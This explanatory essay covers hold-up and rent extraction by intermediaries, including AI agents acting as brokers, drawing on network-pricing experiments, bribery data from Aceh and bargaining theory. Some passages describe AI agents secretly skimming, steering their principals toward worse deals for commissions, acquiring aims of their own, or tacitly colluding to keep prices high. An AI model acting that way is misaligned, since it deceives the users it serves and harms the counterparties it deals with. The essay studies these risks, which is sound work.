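# Hold-up and rent extraction by AI agents acting as intermediaries

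## What does it mean for an AI intermediary to hold up a deal or extract a rent?

An intermediary is a party through which two others make a deal. Spulber (1996), in *Market Microstructure and Intermediation*, counted both firms that buy from suppliers to resell and firms that only help buyers and sellers meet and transact. Wholesalers, estate agents and employment agencies are all intermediaries, and AI agents have begun to act as intermediaries too. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Companies now offer agents that shop, negotiate and direct the work of other agents. Economists have long studied two ways a party to a deal can abuse its position. Rent extraction is taking more of the deal's value than the party's service is worth. Hold-up is demanding better terms once the other side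 can no longer easily walk away.

In a simple example, a buyer values a used lathe at 100, and giving it up costs the seller 60. A sale creates a surplus of 40, the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. The buyer's reservation price is 100, the most they would pay, and the seller's is 60, the least they would accept. Any price between the two leaves both better off, and the price affects only how they split the surplus.

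Now suppose a broker stands between them. The buyer pays 90, the seller receives 70, and the difference of 20 is the broker's take. Finding the two parties, checking the lathe and handling the payment costs the broker 8, including enough profit to make the work worth doing. The other 12 is rent, the part of the take above what the broker needs to supply the service.

Skimming means taking such a rent from a deal that goes through. The broker may do it openly, by quoting a commission of 20 to people who have no alternative, or secretly, by telling the buyer that the seller wants 90 and the seller that the buyer will pay only 70. Stalling means delaying or blocking the deal for gain, as when the broker withholds the buyer's offer until the seller, who needs cash by the end of the month, settles for 62. Steering means directing a client to a worse deal for gain. For example, another owner sells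 an equally good lathe for 80 and pays no commission, but the adviser whom the buyer trusts recommends the one at 90 because that sale pays the adviser 20.

A rent taken from a completed sale only transfers money from the buyer or seller to the broker. Rents harm the economy when they prevent sales. If the seller's cost were 85, the surplus would be 15. That would cover the 8 needed for the broker's work but not its usual take of 20, so a broker that insisted on 20 would prevent a worthwhile sale.

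### Telling a fee from a rent

People have good reasons to pay intermediaries. Peyman Shahidi, a doctoral candidate at MIT quoted in LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, lists three: they cost less than doing the job oneself, they have expertise the customer lacks, or they have done the same transaction many more times. Shahidi expects AI agents to act as intermediaries for the same reasons. Dentler (2026), in the lecture notes *Intermediation as a Coordination Device*, adds trust, since a dealer with a reputation can check a car and guarantee it in a way that a private seller cannot. Intermediaries are still useful when both traders are machines. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cites early research in which agents that dealt with each other directly, with no mechanism to mediate, reached systematically lopsided outcomes.

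Dentler's notes work through a model, first published by Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky in 1987, in which the middleman has no expertise and only meets customers more often. A good is worth 10 to a consumer and costs nothing to make, but storing it costs a producer 0.3 per period. In each period a producer has a 0.1 chance of meeting a consumer and a middleman has a 0.3 chance, and every bargain splits the gain evenly. The middleman's markup is 5, half the good's value. Middlemen still double producers' expected gain per period, from 0.2 to 0.4. If storage cost producers 0.8 per period, they would produce only if middlemen were there to buy.

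Dentler concludes that the coordination service justifies the markup. But with the same numbers, the middleman also earns a rent. Storage costs it 0.5 a period, and it would stay in business at any cost up to 1.5. By the model's formula, a middleman with no inventory expects to earn about 0.33 a period more than it would by leaving the market. An intermediary can therefore double a producer's gains and still collect a rent, so showing that its service is useful does not establish whether its price is a fee.

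A better test is whether the intermediary would still supply the same service, at the same quality, for a smaller take. The rent is the most the take could fall before the intermediary would refuse or lower the quality. Outsiders can rarely observe that amount, so they have to infer it from what a rival charges for the same job, what the work costs, and whether the take rises with the work or with the surplus. If the buyer's value rose from 100 to 140 and the broker's take rose from 20 to 40 for the same search and paperwork, cost would be a poor explanation for the increase. The test can mislead, though. Successful deals have to pay for failed ones, so a broker that spends 2 on each attempt and closes one in four needs 8 from each deal it closes. A guarantee also costs more to honour on a more expensive machine, so a higher take may reflect a higher cost.

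AI may shift the line between fee and rent. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models intermediaries' margins as partly a product of information friction (the cost of searching, comparing and switching) and partly a return on services such as accountability and physical distribution. AI agents reduce the informational part. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) likewise expects creators to keep using intermediaries that finance new work, bear market risk or widen an audience. These are arguments about where margins should go, not measurements. The same reasoning applies to AI intermediaries. If an agent cuts the cost of brokering the lathe from 8 to 1 and still takes 20, nearly all of the take becomes rent.

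### Four roles

Dentler sorts intermediaries by whether they own the good, bear risk, control who meets whom, and create or process information. By these criteria, an AI agent can act for one side, broker between both, resell the good, or run the market or team in which others work.

The clearest case of an agent for one side is Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a week-long experiment in which agents running the company's Claude models bought and sold on behalf of employees in its San Francisco office. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* (2026) reports that 69 employees had $100 each, and that Claude first interviewed them about what they would sell, what they wanted, their target prices and their preferred negotiating style. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that no person approved deals during the run. An agent in this role knows something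 close to the reservation price of its principal, the person or firm it acts for. It could reveal that price to the other side, or steer the principal towards whoever pays it. It has less scope to skim money unless the payment also passes through it.

A broker who deals with both sides knows both sets of terms, and each side may learn the other's only from the broker. This makes it easy for the broker to take a secret cut or, because it carries the messages, to stall the deal. Clear AI examples are scarce. *Europe just connected listings directly to ChatGPT, Claude* (Palmquist, 2026) reports that a large European property network has opened its whole catalogue to AI systems, which puts an assistant between the house-hunter and the listing. But an assistant that retrieves listings has a much smaller role than one that carries offers and counter-offers. More than 240 property brokerages use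 BrokerBot, according to *BrokerBot eyes next brokerage automation phase after seed round* (Delozier, 2026), but it is an even weaker example because it assists human brokers, who remain the intermediaries.

A reseller buys at 70 and sells at 90 on its own account. Anthropic also tried this role in Project Vend, where Claude ran a small business from the company's office. A reseller owes the buyer no advice and bears the loss on unsold stock, so more of its margin is likely to be a fee rather than a rent. It can still extract a rent by concealing what it paid or by holding back stock until the price rises.

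The operator sets the terms on which others meet. *Single-Item Auctions with a Monopolist Intermediary* (2026) analyses a platform that routes bids to a seller and can censor some of them and insert its own. Such an operator could suppress the buyer's bid for the lathe, win the lathe with a bid of 65 and resell it at 90. The paper is theoretical and does not document a case, but it predicts that platforms through which AI agents reach data and models will gain this power as they grow. An agent can also operate a team. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes systems in which a supervisor agent splits up a task, assigns the pieces to specialised agents and combines the results. If those specialists belonged to different firms and charged for their work, the supervisor could steer jobs to a favoured one or hold back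 another's results.

How much any of these roles yields depends on whether the buyer and seller can reach each other some other way.

### Hold-up

In a hold-up, one side makes an investment it cannot recover elsewhere, and the other then demands better terms. Skimming and steering don't require this prior commitment, only a victim who wants to trade. The word "hold-up" once meant the robbery of travellers on trains and coaches. In *The holdup game*, Brooks (2020) traces how it came to include a lawful kind of extortion in early twentieth-century America, and credits a 1976 article by Victor Goldberg with its modern use in economics.

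Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) give the classic account in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. Their example is a printing press that its owner installs for one publisher at an agreed rent. Once the press is in place, moving it is expensive, and the next-best customer would pay much less. The publisher can plead hard times and push the rent down almost to that customer's offer, and the owner will keep the press running because the alternative pays even less. The owner can also pressure the publisher. If a newspaper has no other press quickly available, an interruption would badly hurt it, so the owner can allege breakdowns and ask for more. Even an enforceable contract protects the parties only partly, since either can use the delay of litigation as leverage.

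The stronger party here can seize a quasi-rent, the amount an asset earns in its present use beyond what it could earn in the next best one. Klein and his co-authors distinguish this from a monopoly rent. Even if many press owners compete for the publisher's contract, the winner is exposed from the day the press is installed, so competition before a deal does not rule out hold-up after it. Hold-up also causes harm beyond the transfer itself, because firms that fear it pay for standby facilities they would not otherwise want, or avoid specialised investments altogether.

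In the 1970s and 1980s, Oliver Williamson made this danger a central reason why firms bring some transactions in-house. As Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) recounts, he argued that an investor may be willing to commit only inside a single firm, because bargaining under an incomplete contract would expose the investment to expropriation. In 1986, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart formalized the idea in a model where no contract can cover everything, so whoever owns an asset decides who may use it. That right improves the owner's bargaining position and therefore the owner's incentive to invest. Hart and John Moore extended the model to many parties in 1990 and found, in a result that bears directly on intermediaries, that ownership by an outsider is inefficient because the outsider can deny the asset to both people who need it.

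Those models concern machines and firms, so applying them to AI intermediaries takes some inference. The likely counterparts of the printing press are investments that are worth much less with any other agent. For example, a seller may rebuild its stock system around one shopping agent's requirements, or a buyer may leave years of preferences and purchase records with an agent that offers no way to export them.

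### Who receives the gain

When an agent wins an extra 12, the money usually goes to someone else, who may be its principal, its operator (the company that runs the agent and sets its standing instructions) or its developer (the company that trained the underlying model). One firm can have more than one of these roles, as Anthropic did when it both developed and ran the agents in Project Deal.

If a buyer's agent bargains the lathe down to 62, the principal gains 38. The seller may resent the price, but the agent keeps none of the gain and so extracts no rent. When the platform hosting the sale supplies the agent, the platform can extract one. LaMontagne describes a distinction that researchers at MIT draw between a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform lends to its visitors, and a "bring-your-own" agent, which the user controls and uses across sites. The lent agent has better access to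 the platform's data, but it may never show the user a competitor's product, and the platform keeps the resulting gain. American courts are already considering which outside agents a shopping site must admit. A developer's gain can be less visible. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) raises the possibility that a firm could sell agents to many competing sellers and that these agents could happen to be good at keeping prices high, which would amount to indirect collusion.

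The difficulty is an instance of the principal-agent problem, in which someone delegates a task to an agent who knows more and may want something else. Rauba and colleagues describe its two standard parts. With hidden information, the agent knows something relevant before the principal hires it, as a used-car seller knows the car's faults. With hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does after being hired. Agency loss is the gap between the result the principal wanted and the one it gets. In their example, a mine owner who cannot observe effort pays a fixed wage, gets little work and expects a profit of 1,000. A bonus of 100 for finding gold makes hard work worthwhile for the worker and raises the expected profit to about 1,433. Pay tied to results can also work against the principal. For example, an adviser who earns a commission from sellers has an incentive to steer clients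 toward them.

Not all extraction by AI agents is agency loss, though, because an agent can take value from others while following its instructions exactly. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) told buyer agents instructed to maximise profit that a seller had already paid to adapt a unit for them, and asked what they would offer for it. The agents offered almost nothing, although the test included no live seller to answer the offers and no intermediary. A broker that skims 12 from the lathe sale because its operator told it to maximise commission revenue is obedient in the same way. The buyer and seller lose, and the operator gets what it asked for. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that agents faithful to different people will still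 come into conflict when those people's interests diverge.

Agents that follow orders can even destroy the whole surplus. Hadfield and Koh recall Thomas Schelling's observation that a negotiator gains by sending a delegate who is less eager to agree, and note that an AI agent's preferences are, in principle, far easier to choose than a human delegate's. If the buyer's agent is told to refuse any price above 65, the seller's agent is told to refuse any price below 95, and both obey, the lathe will go unsold.

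Betrayal is the opposite case, in which the agent works against the principal it is supposed to serve, as when a buyer's agent steers the buyer to the lathe at 90 for the commission. With AI agents, it is not always obvious who has betrayed whom. If the operator's hidden instructions call for the steering, the software is following instructions and the operator has deceived the user. If no one asked for it, the agent has acquired an aim of its own. Rauba and colleagues take this possibility seriously because of experiments in simulated settings. A simpler failure falls between these two cases. An instruction such as "find me a cheap lathe" omits most of what the buyer cares about, and Hadfield and Koh compare such gaps to those in an incomplete contract. The buyer may then end up with a bad machine even though nobody profited or disobeyed.

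The distinction matters for both remedies and liability. Training an agent to follow instructions more faithfully reduces betrayal, but it does not protect the people an obedient agent negotiates against, and may leave them worse off. On liability, one option Hadfield and Koh consider is to require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or firm answerable for all its actions. Conventional agency law, however, holds principals responsible only for acts within the authority they gave or appeared to give. If an owner's only instruction was to make a million dollars, a court would have very little basis for deciding where that authority ended.

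## What gives an intermediary the power to demand a share?

A broker can keep charging 20 for work that costs it 8 as long as the buyer and seller have no cheaper way to reach each other. Economists study this by drawing a market as a network, with points for traders and lines between those who can deal with each other. *Trading in Networks* (Choi, Galeotti and Goyal, 2014) models pricing in such networks and tests the model on paid volunteers.

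The model has a seller, a buyer and any number of intermediaries. A path is a chain of connected intermediaries from the seller to the buyer. All intermediaries post prices simultaneously, and the cost of a path is the sum of the prices along it. The good moves along the cheapest path, with ties broken at random, provided that this path costs no more than the surplus from the deal. Intermediaries on the chosen path receive the prices they posted, and the others receive nothing. If the cheapest path costs more than the surplus, the deal fails and nobody earns anything. Intermediaries have no costs in this model, so everything they receive is rent.

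An intermediary is critical if it lies on every path between a given buyer and seller. Choi and his co-authors give the example of a tourist travelling from a home in London to the Louvre. Taxis, buses and the Underground all go to St Pancras station, and the tourist has a similar choice in Paris. But only Eurostar runs trains between the two cities, so it is critical to this journey, unlike the taxi firms.

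A related measure, betweenness, is the share of all paths on which an intermediary lies. A critical intermediary has a betweenness of 1. One that lies on nine paths out of ten scores 0.9, but despite this high score, a buyer can avoid it by taking the tenth path. Other common measures of centrality can understate an intermediary's power. In a single chain of four brokers, they rank the middle two above the outer two, although any of the four could block the deal.

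The earlier lathe example, with its surplus of 40, shows how a rival limits what a broker can take. Suppose two brokers can each connect the buyer and seller. If one asks for 20, the other can win the deal by asking for 19, and so on. If the work costs them nothing, this undercutting continues until the take reaches zero. If it costs each of them 8, the undercutting stops at 8, so the winner still collects a fee but earns no rent. Now suppose one broker leaves. The other can ask for all 40, because at any lower price it could ask for a little more without losing the sale. If its costs are 8, its rent is 32.

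### Why theory leaves the split open

Longer paths allow more outcomes. Suppose the lathe has to pass through two critical brokers in a row. They might ask for 20 each, or for 35 and 5. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither broker could gain by changing only its own price. Both asking for 40 is also an equilibrium. The total of 80 prevents the deal, and a broker acting alone could make it possible only by charging nothing.

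Competition between paths can fail for the same reason. Suppose the buyer can choose between two paths with two brokers on each, and the surplus is 40. If the brokers on one path ask for 40 each and those on the other ask for 20 each, the brokers on the cheaper path take the entire surplus, although none of the four is critical. Neither broker on the expensive path can undercut them, because the other's price already uses up the surplus. Some networks with critical intermediaries even have equilibria in which the critical ones charge nothing and others on the path collect the whole surplus.

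Choi and colleagues tried several standard ways of ruling out implausible equilibria. Some were so strict that no equilibrium survived in certain networks, and others excluded too little. When everyone knows what the deal is worth, the theory establishes that the intermediaries in a completed deal together take either none of its value or all of it, and that they take all of it if any of them is critical. The theory does not determine how they divide that value among themselves.

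### What people did in critical positions

The researchers therefore ran the game with 156 students at University College London in 2012. Each student played 60 rounds, taking a new position in the network each time. The students knew that a deal was worth 100 tokens. Some played in rings of 4, 6 or 10 traders, where two paths always joined the buyer and seller. Others played in a ring of six hubs, each with two outlying traders who could reach the rest of the market only through their hub. Intermediaries took the following shares of the surplus in completed deals over the last 20 rounds.

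| Position of the intermediaries | Share of the surplus they took |
|---|---|
| Ring of 4, none critical | about 5% |
| Rings of 6 and 10, none critical | 10–20% |
| Hub network, none critical | about 28% |
| Hub network, some critical and some competing | 62–83% |
| Hub network, two critical in a row | about 96% |
| Hub network, one critical and no others | 99% |

When critical and competing intermediaries worked on the same deal, the critical ones received 67 to 80 percent of the total take, although they never outnumbered the others. In one arrangement, every route passed through a critical trader and then split into a short branch with one competitor and a long branch with three. The critical trader asked for about 50 tokens, the lone competitor about 24 and the other three about 8 each. The two branches therefore cost roughly the same, and competition between them held down their prices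 but not the critical trader's. Traders also coordinated better than the theory required, completing every deal in the rings and about 95 percent of those in the hub network.

The 99 percent figure is far above what people usually keep in dictator games, where one player decides how to divide a sum with another. The researchers suggest that participants felt they had earned their position. In the experiment, a sale also went through automatically at any total up to 100, whereas a real buyer might refuse an agent that demanded nearly the whole surplus, even if refusing meant a loss.

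Intermediaries can charge high prices even when none of them is critical, meaning that every path must pass through it. *Effect of network topology and node centrality on trading* (Cardoso, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2020) tested the same pricing game in networks of 26 people with about three links each and no critical positions. The cheapest path cost an average of 28 tokens out of 100 in randomly linked networks. In "small-world" networks, which combine mostly local links with a few shortcuts, it cost 77, and nearly a third of deals failed. The share of all paths that ran through an intermediary predicted neither its price nor its earnings. Intermediaries on the shortest paths earned more, but only because deals passed through them more often.

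Participants in these networks seemed to raise their price after a round in which they had been on the winning path and lower it otherwise. The increases were larger than the cuts, so prices gradually rose where competition was weak. In the researchers' simulations, prices were lower in networks with more paths that shared no intermediaries. Two overlapping routes therefore protect a buyer less than two fully separate ones. Criticality reliably produces large rents in small networks, but rents can also be large when no intermediary is critical.

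In theory, intermediaries can also earn rents for reasons that have little to do with their position. *Liquidity Risk in Sequential Trading Networks* (Kariv, Kotowski and Leister, 2018) presents a model and an experiment in which intermediaries with several rivals at every stage earn rents because each keeps its budget private. *Intermediation as Rent Extraction* (Farboodi, Jarosch and Menzio) models a market in which some traders can commit to take-it-or-leave-it offers and others cannot. Those who can commit become intermediaries, trading on behalf of the rest to extract more from third parties. The ability to refuse all haggling, which an operator can easily give a software agent, could therefore benefit even an agent with many rivals.

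A monopolist intermediary may also demand less than the maximum if it fears losing its position. *Platform Competition as Network Contestability* (Gilles and Diamantaras, 2013) models a sole middleman that sets its fee allowing for the chance that a competitor might appear. The middleman charges the maximum if it thinks competition is unlikely and expects few customers to stay loyal if a competitor does appear. It charges competitive fees only if it thinks a challenge is likely and expects enough customers to stay loyal to make lower fees worthwhile.

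### When traders build the network

Traders can sometimes avoid a critical intermediary by forming new connections. Choi, Goyal and Moisan (2023) tested this in *Brokerage rents and intermediation networks* by letting groups of 10, 50 and 100 people build their own networks. Each pair connected directly or through others created 10 points to share. A link required both people's consent and cost each person 8, 40 or 80 points, depending on group size. According to *Brokerage* (2022), an earlier and fuller version of the study, participants could see the whole network on screen and add or drop links at any time during a six-minute round.

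The researchers compared two rules for dividing the points. Under criticality pricing, a pair shared its 10 points equally with any intermediaries that were critical to it, and other intermediaries received nothing. Under betweenness pricing, the pair shared them with the intermediaries on the shortest path, even if a longer path could have bypassed them.

Under criticality pricing, participants built large interconnected loops. A loop gives everyone on it a second route to the others, so no one on it is critical and brokerage rents disappear. The most common choice was to hold exactly two links, which was also the most profitable. In groups of every size, the highest earner made only two to three times as much as the median participant.

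Betweenness pricing produced a few hubs with a very large number of links. The highest earner made about twice the median in groups of 10, 16 times the median in groups of 50 and 35 times in groups of 100. The payoff formula explains why group size matters. In a pure star of 100 people, where one hub connects everyone else, the hub collects a third of the value from each of 4,851 pairs and earns about 8,745 points after paying for its links, compared with 252 for each of the others. Competition to become a hub was also wasteful. In groups of 100, people with 10 to 15 links lost 112 points on average, while those with a single link gained 176.

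The experiment shows that the same people, with the same freedom to form links, will compete rents away if buyers can use any detour but will create dominant brokers if deals always take the shortest path. Both rules were part of the experiment's design, so it cannot show which one a real market would follow.

### Several critical intermediaries in a row

The discussion so far assumes that everyone knows what the deal is worth. Choi, Galeotti and Goyal also analyse the case in which the intermediaries do not know, and in that case the length of the chain matters. Suppose the deal's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and *n* critical intermediaries each post a price. The deal goes through only if its value is at least the sum of their prices.

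If one intermediary asks for *p* and the others together ask for *q*, the chance of a deal is 1 − *p* − *q*, so that intermediary expects to earn *p*(1 − *p* − *q*). A higher price earns it more from each completed deal but makes a deal less likely, and its expected earnings are highest when *p* = (1 − *q*)/2. All *n* intermediaries face the same problem, so they ask for the same price, and *q* = (*n* − 1)*p*. Each therefore asks for 1/(*n* + 1). The total price is *n*/(*n* + 1), and the chance of a deal is 1/(*n* + 1).

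Choi, Galeotti and Goyal tested this prediction at the University of Essex in 2013, with values drawn at random from 1 to 100. The table puts their results on the same scale of 0 to 1.

| Critical intermediaries | Predicted price of each | Predicted total | Predicted chance of a deal | Average price in the laboratory | Share of deals completed in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
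| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

Each intermediary asks for less as the chain grows, but the total they ask for rises and more deals fail. Economists call this double marginalization. Each intermediary adds its own margin and ignores the business the others lose as a result, so together they charge more than would maximize their combined earnings. Four separate intermediaries can expect to earn 0.16 between them. If one firm owned all four positions, it would ask for 0.50 in total, complete half the deals and expect to earn 0.25, and the buyer and seller would also be better off.

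Participants asked for less than the model predicts, especially in short chains. A moderate dislike of risk would explain most of the gap, since a lower price makes a sale more likely. The general pattern held, and with six critical intermediaries only a quarter of deals went through.

The result depends on intermediaries posting prices that others must accept or reject. In *Searching and Bargaining with Middlemen* (Nguyen, Subramanian and Berry, 2018), prices are negotiated instead, and many middlemen compete in each position. As traders lose less by waiting, a middleman's fee per deal shrinks towards zero, because producers and consumers can hold out for better terms. That would be encouraging for software agents that can wait and search easily, but the model assumes there is no single critical broker, which is what causes the trouble in the chain.

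### Checkpoints on the road from Aceh

The best field evidence on such chains comes from bribery. For *The Simple Economics of Extortion* (Olken and Barron, 2009), surveyors rode with truck drivers on 304 trips to and from the Indonesian province of Aceh and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station attendants. The payments came to about $40 a trip, or 13 percent of its cost. Because drivers had no good alternative road, nearly every checkpoint was critical to completing the trip.

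A peace agreement in 2005 created something close to an experiment. The government withdrew more than 30,000 soldiers and police from Aceh but left those in neighbouring North Sumatra in place. On a route that crossed both provinces, the number of checkpoints in Aceh fell from about 31 to fewer than 3 during the study, while the number in North Sumatra stayed at about 12. Bribes in North Sumatra rose, which would not have happened if each checkpoint had charged a fixed amount. Olken and Barron estimate that each 10 percent fall in the number of checkpoints on the route raised the average bribe at the remaining ones by roughly 5 to 8 percent.

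This response undid part of the benefit of removing checkpoints. Across the two routes studied, drivers reported about 90 checkpoints before the withdrawal and met about 18 afterwards. Olken and Barron calculate that this 80 percent reduction cut total checkpoint payments by only 51 percent.

The results fit the chain model in direction but not in size. Applied literally, the formula predicts that 18 critical checkpoints would take 95 percent of the highest possible value and let only one trip in 19 go ahead, and that cutting their number from 90 to 18 would lower the total price by just 4 percent. In fact, trucks kept running, and a typical bribe was about a dollar or less. Olken and Barron suggest that officers may have held back for fear that high bribes would provoke a political backlash. Their main estimates don't rule out that a central authority set the prices, but a comparison of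 districts within Aceh suggests that checkpoints set them at least partly on their own.

Bribes also rose along the road, by about 16 percent between the start and the end of a trip on the route with the sharp fall in checkpoints. Olken and Barron explain this as hold-up. Officers bargain with the driver one after another, and at the last checkpoint the driver has only one payment left to make before collecting the full value of the trip. If each officer could win half of what was at stake, the last would get half the value of the trip and the one before only a quarter. The second route showed no such pattern, possibly because officers there could not tell which trucks were stopping at cities along the way.

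### How an AI agent could become critical

Even in a market with many competing agents, each user can depend on a single one, because an intermediary is critical relative to a particular buyer and seller. An agent could become critical through exclusive credentials, stored memory, being the default option or its position in a chain of subcontractors. All four are inferences from the network models. The AI papers discussed here describe some of these arrangements, but none measures rent that an agent earned from one.

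Exclusive credentials come closest to the strict definition. Suppose a company gives a single purchasing agent the only login to a supplier's ordering system and sole authority over the account that pays for orders. Every deal with that supplier must then pass through the agent. The agent's power would last only until the company could issue new credentials, so it would matter most for urgent deals. An agent may also depend on others. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes financial agents that may rely on an outside model, a data provider, a digital wallet operator or another agent. Any of these could block a payment if it had no substitute.

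Stored memory gives an agent less bargaining power than a critical intermediary has, because the buyer can still use another agent. But a new agent will serve the buyer less well until it has learned their preferences. This worsens the buyer's outside option, which is what they get by walking away. If having to train a new agent is equivalent to losing 5, the old one can charge up to 5 more in total than its rivals before the buyer gains by leaving. It cannot take the whole surplus, as a critical intermediary could.

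Default placement does not make an agent critical in the formal sense, since the user could open another app. Its effect depends on how often people look for alternatives and switch, which is an empirical question. If they or their software compare every route, the market should resemble the loops that formed under criticality pricing. If they use whatever agent appears first, the default agent gains the advantage of a hub on the shortest path.

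Subcontracting could place several critical agents in a row. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes tasks that pass from a user to a coordinating agent, then to a specialist and then to a tool. It calculates that if each step loses 3 percent of what the user wanted, a chain of five agents loses about 14 percent and a chain of ten about 26 percent. The 3 percent rate is an assumption, and the figures concern the user's intentions, not prices.

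Prices would follow the chain formula only if each agent had no substitute and set its price without knowing the value of the job. With four such agents, one job in five would go ahead. A coordinator that collected competing quotes before starting work would avoid most of the problem. If it negotiated with each agent during the work instead, the Aceh evidence suggests that the agents needed near the end would have the most leverage.

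Researchers have begun to build markets where they could compare critical suppliers with replaceable ones. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) had 25 language-model agents hire one another for tasks such as coding and data analysis. Agents could not do their own tasks, and they submitted sealed bids for other agents' work. They settled into buying and selling roles and formed reciprocal trading relationships. But five agents had each type of skill, so none was the only one of its type, and the experiment did not make this comparison.

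Market designers can also create or avoid critical positions. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market for studying AI agents, lets any agent find and contact any other, to prevent closed "walled gardens". Open technical standards for payments and connections do not guarantee such access, because agents that use them often still go through platforms like the one *Single-Item Auctions with a Monopolist Intermediary* analyses. *Agent Exchange* (2025) proposes a central auction platform that would broadcast users' requests to groups of agents and collect their bids. This platform would be critical to every deal unless users could also hire the agents another way, such as directly.

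## How much can a better-informed broker take?

A critical broker can demand the whole surplus only if it knows how large the surplus is, as the students in the London experiment did. Most brokers have to guess what the buyer would pay and what the seller would accept, and they lose the deal if they ask for too much. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) works out the losses this ignorance causes, first for two traders bargaining alone and then for traders who can deal only through a broker.

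### Bargaining without a broker

The seller knows what giving up the good would cost them, *c*, and the buyer knows what it is worth to them, *v*. Each knows only the range in which the other's number lies. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that if the two ranges overlap and any number within them is possible, no bargaining procedure, including haggling and sealed bids, can ensure that they trade whenever *v* is greater than *c* and not otherwise. The theorem assumes that both traders act in their own interest, that neither takes part at an expected loss, and that no outsider subsidizes them.

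The obstacle is that both traders can gain by lying. A buyer who would pay 0.9 might claim a limit of 0.7 to get a lower price, and a seller with a cost of 0.2 might claim 0.4 to get a higher one. One way to remove this incentive is to charge the buyer the seller's reported cost and pay the seller the buyer's reported value, so that neither trader's report affects their own price. But someone then has to cover the difference between value and cost, *v* − *c*, on every deal.

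In the standard example, the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The value exceeds the cost half the time, and then by 1/3 on average, so completing every worthwhile deal would create an expected surplus of 1/6. It would also require a subsidy at least as large as that surplus.

Without a subsidy, the best procedure completes a deal only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. A simple game achieves this: both traders name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium of this game in which the seller asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. If the cost is 0.4 and the value is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they miss a deal worth 0.2.

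A positive gap of size *d* between *v* and *c* has a probability density of 1 − *d*. If deals go through only when the gap is at least *t*, the expected surplus is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from *t* to 1, which equals 1/6 − *t*²/2 + *t*³/3. With *t* = 1/4, this is 9/64, or about 84 percent of the 1/6 expected when *t* = 0.

The loss arises because the traders are unsure whether any price would suit them both. If everyone knew that the buyer valued the lathe at 90 or more and that it cost the seller at most 70, every sale would go through at a fixed price of 80.

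### A broker that has to guess

Now suppose the traders can deal only through a broker that knows the ranges but not the numbers. If the broker charges the buyer a price *p*, a share 1 − *p* of possible buyers would accept. By lowering the price slightly, the broker gains *p* from each newly willing buyer but gives a discount to everyone who would have paid more. The net gain per newly willing buyer is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1.

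Economists call this net amount the buyer's virtual value. It is what the buyer would pay, minus the discounts the broker must give keener buyers if it serves this one. Without those discounts, keener buyers could pretend to be less keen. The general formula is *v* − (1 − *F*(*v*))/*f*(*v*), where *F*(*v*) is the chance that a buyer's value is below *v* and *f*(*v*) is the probability density at *v*. Similarly, to attract a reluctant seller, the broker must pay more to every seller who would have taken less. The seller's virtual cost is therefore higher than the real cost, and in this example it is 2*c*.

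The broker earns the most by completing a deal only when the virtual value is at least the virtual cost. Here that means 2*v* − 1 ≥ 2*c*, so *v* must exceed *c* by at least 1/2. If the value is 0.8 and the cost is 0.5, the virtual value is 0.6 and the virtual cost is 1, so the broker blocks a deal that would have created a surplus of 0.3.

When a deal goes through, the broker can charge the buyer *c* + 1/2 and pay the seller *v* − 1/2. If the buyer's value is 0.9 and the seller's cost is 0.2, the buyer pays 0.7 and the seller receives 0.4. The broker takes 0.3, and the buyer and seller gain 0.2 each. Both can safely report the truth, because a trader's report affects whether the deal happens but not that trader's own price.

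With *t* = 1/2, the expected surplus is 1/12. One deal in eight goes through, and the broker earns an average of 1/3 on each of those, so its expected profit is 1/24. The broker therefore destroys half of the possible gains and takes half of what remains. The buyer and seller together expect 1/24, less than a third of what the best direct bargaining would give them.

This result depends on the broker keeping to its rule. After hearing honest reports of 0.8 and 0.5, it could profit by charging the buyer 0.75 and paying the seller 0.55. But traders who expected this would stop reporting honestly.

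### A broker that knows both prices

A broker that knows both the seller's cost and the buyer's value can buy at that cost and resell at that value, as Zhang (2017) notes in *Resolving Informational Inefficiencies In Bilateral Trade*. Every worthwhile deal goes through, and the broker takes the whole expected gain of 1/6. For the lathe, it would pay the seller 60, charge the buyer 100 and keep 40.

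Zhang also derives the most profitable rule for a broker with less precise knowledge, such as whether the buyer's value and the seller's cost each lie in the bottom, middle or top third of their range. The table applies that rule to the standard example. It also includes a broker that knows the buyer's value exactly but only the range of the seller's cost. This broker charges the buyer *v* and earns most by offering the seller *v*/2.

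| What the broker knows | Gains lost | Broker's share | Buyer and seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No broker, best direct bargaining | 16% | none | 84% |
| Only the ranges | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Which third each number is in | 24% | 41% | 35% |
| The buyer's value exactly, the seller's range | 25% | 50% | 25%, all to the seller |
| Both numbers exactly | 0% | 100% | 0% |

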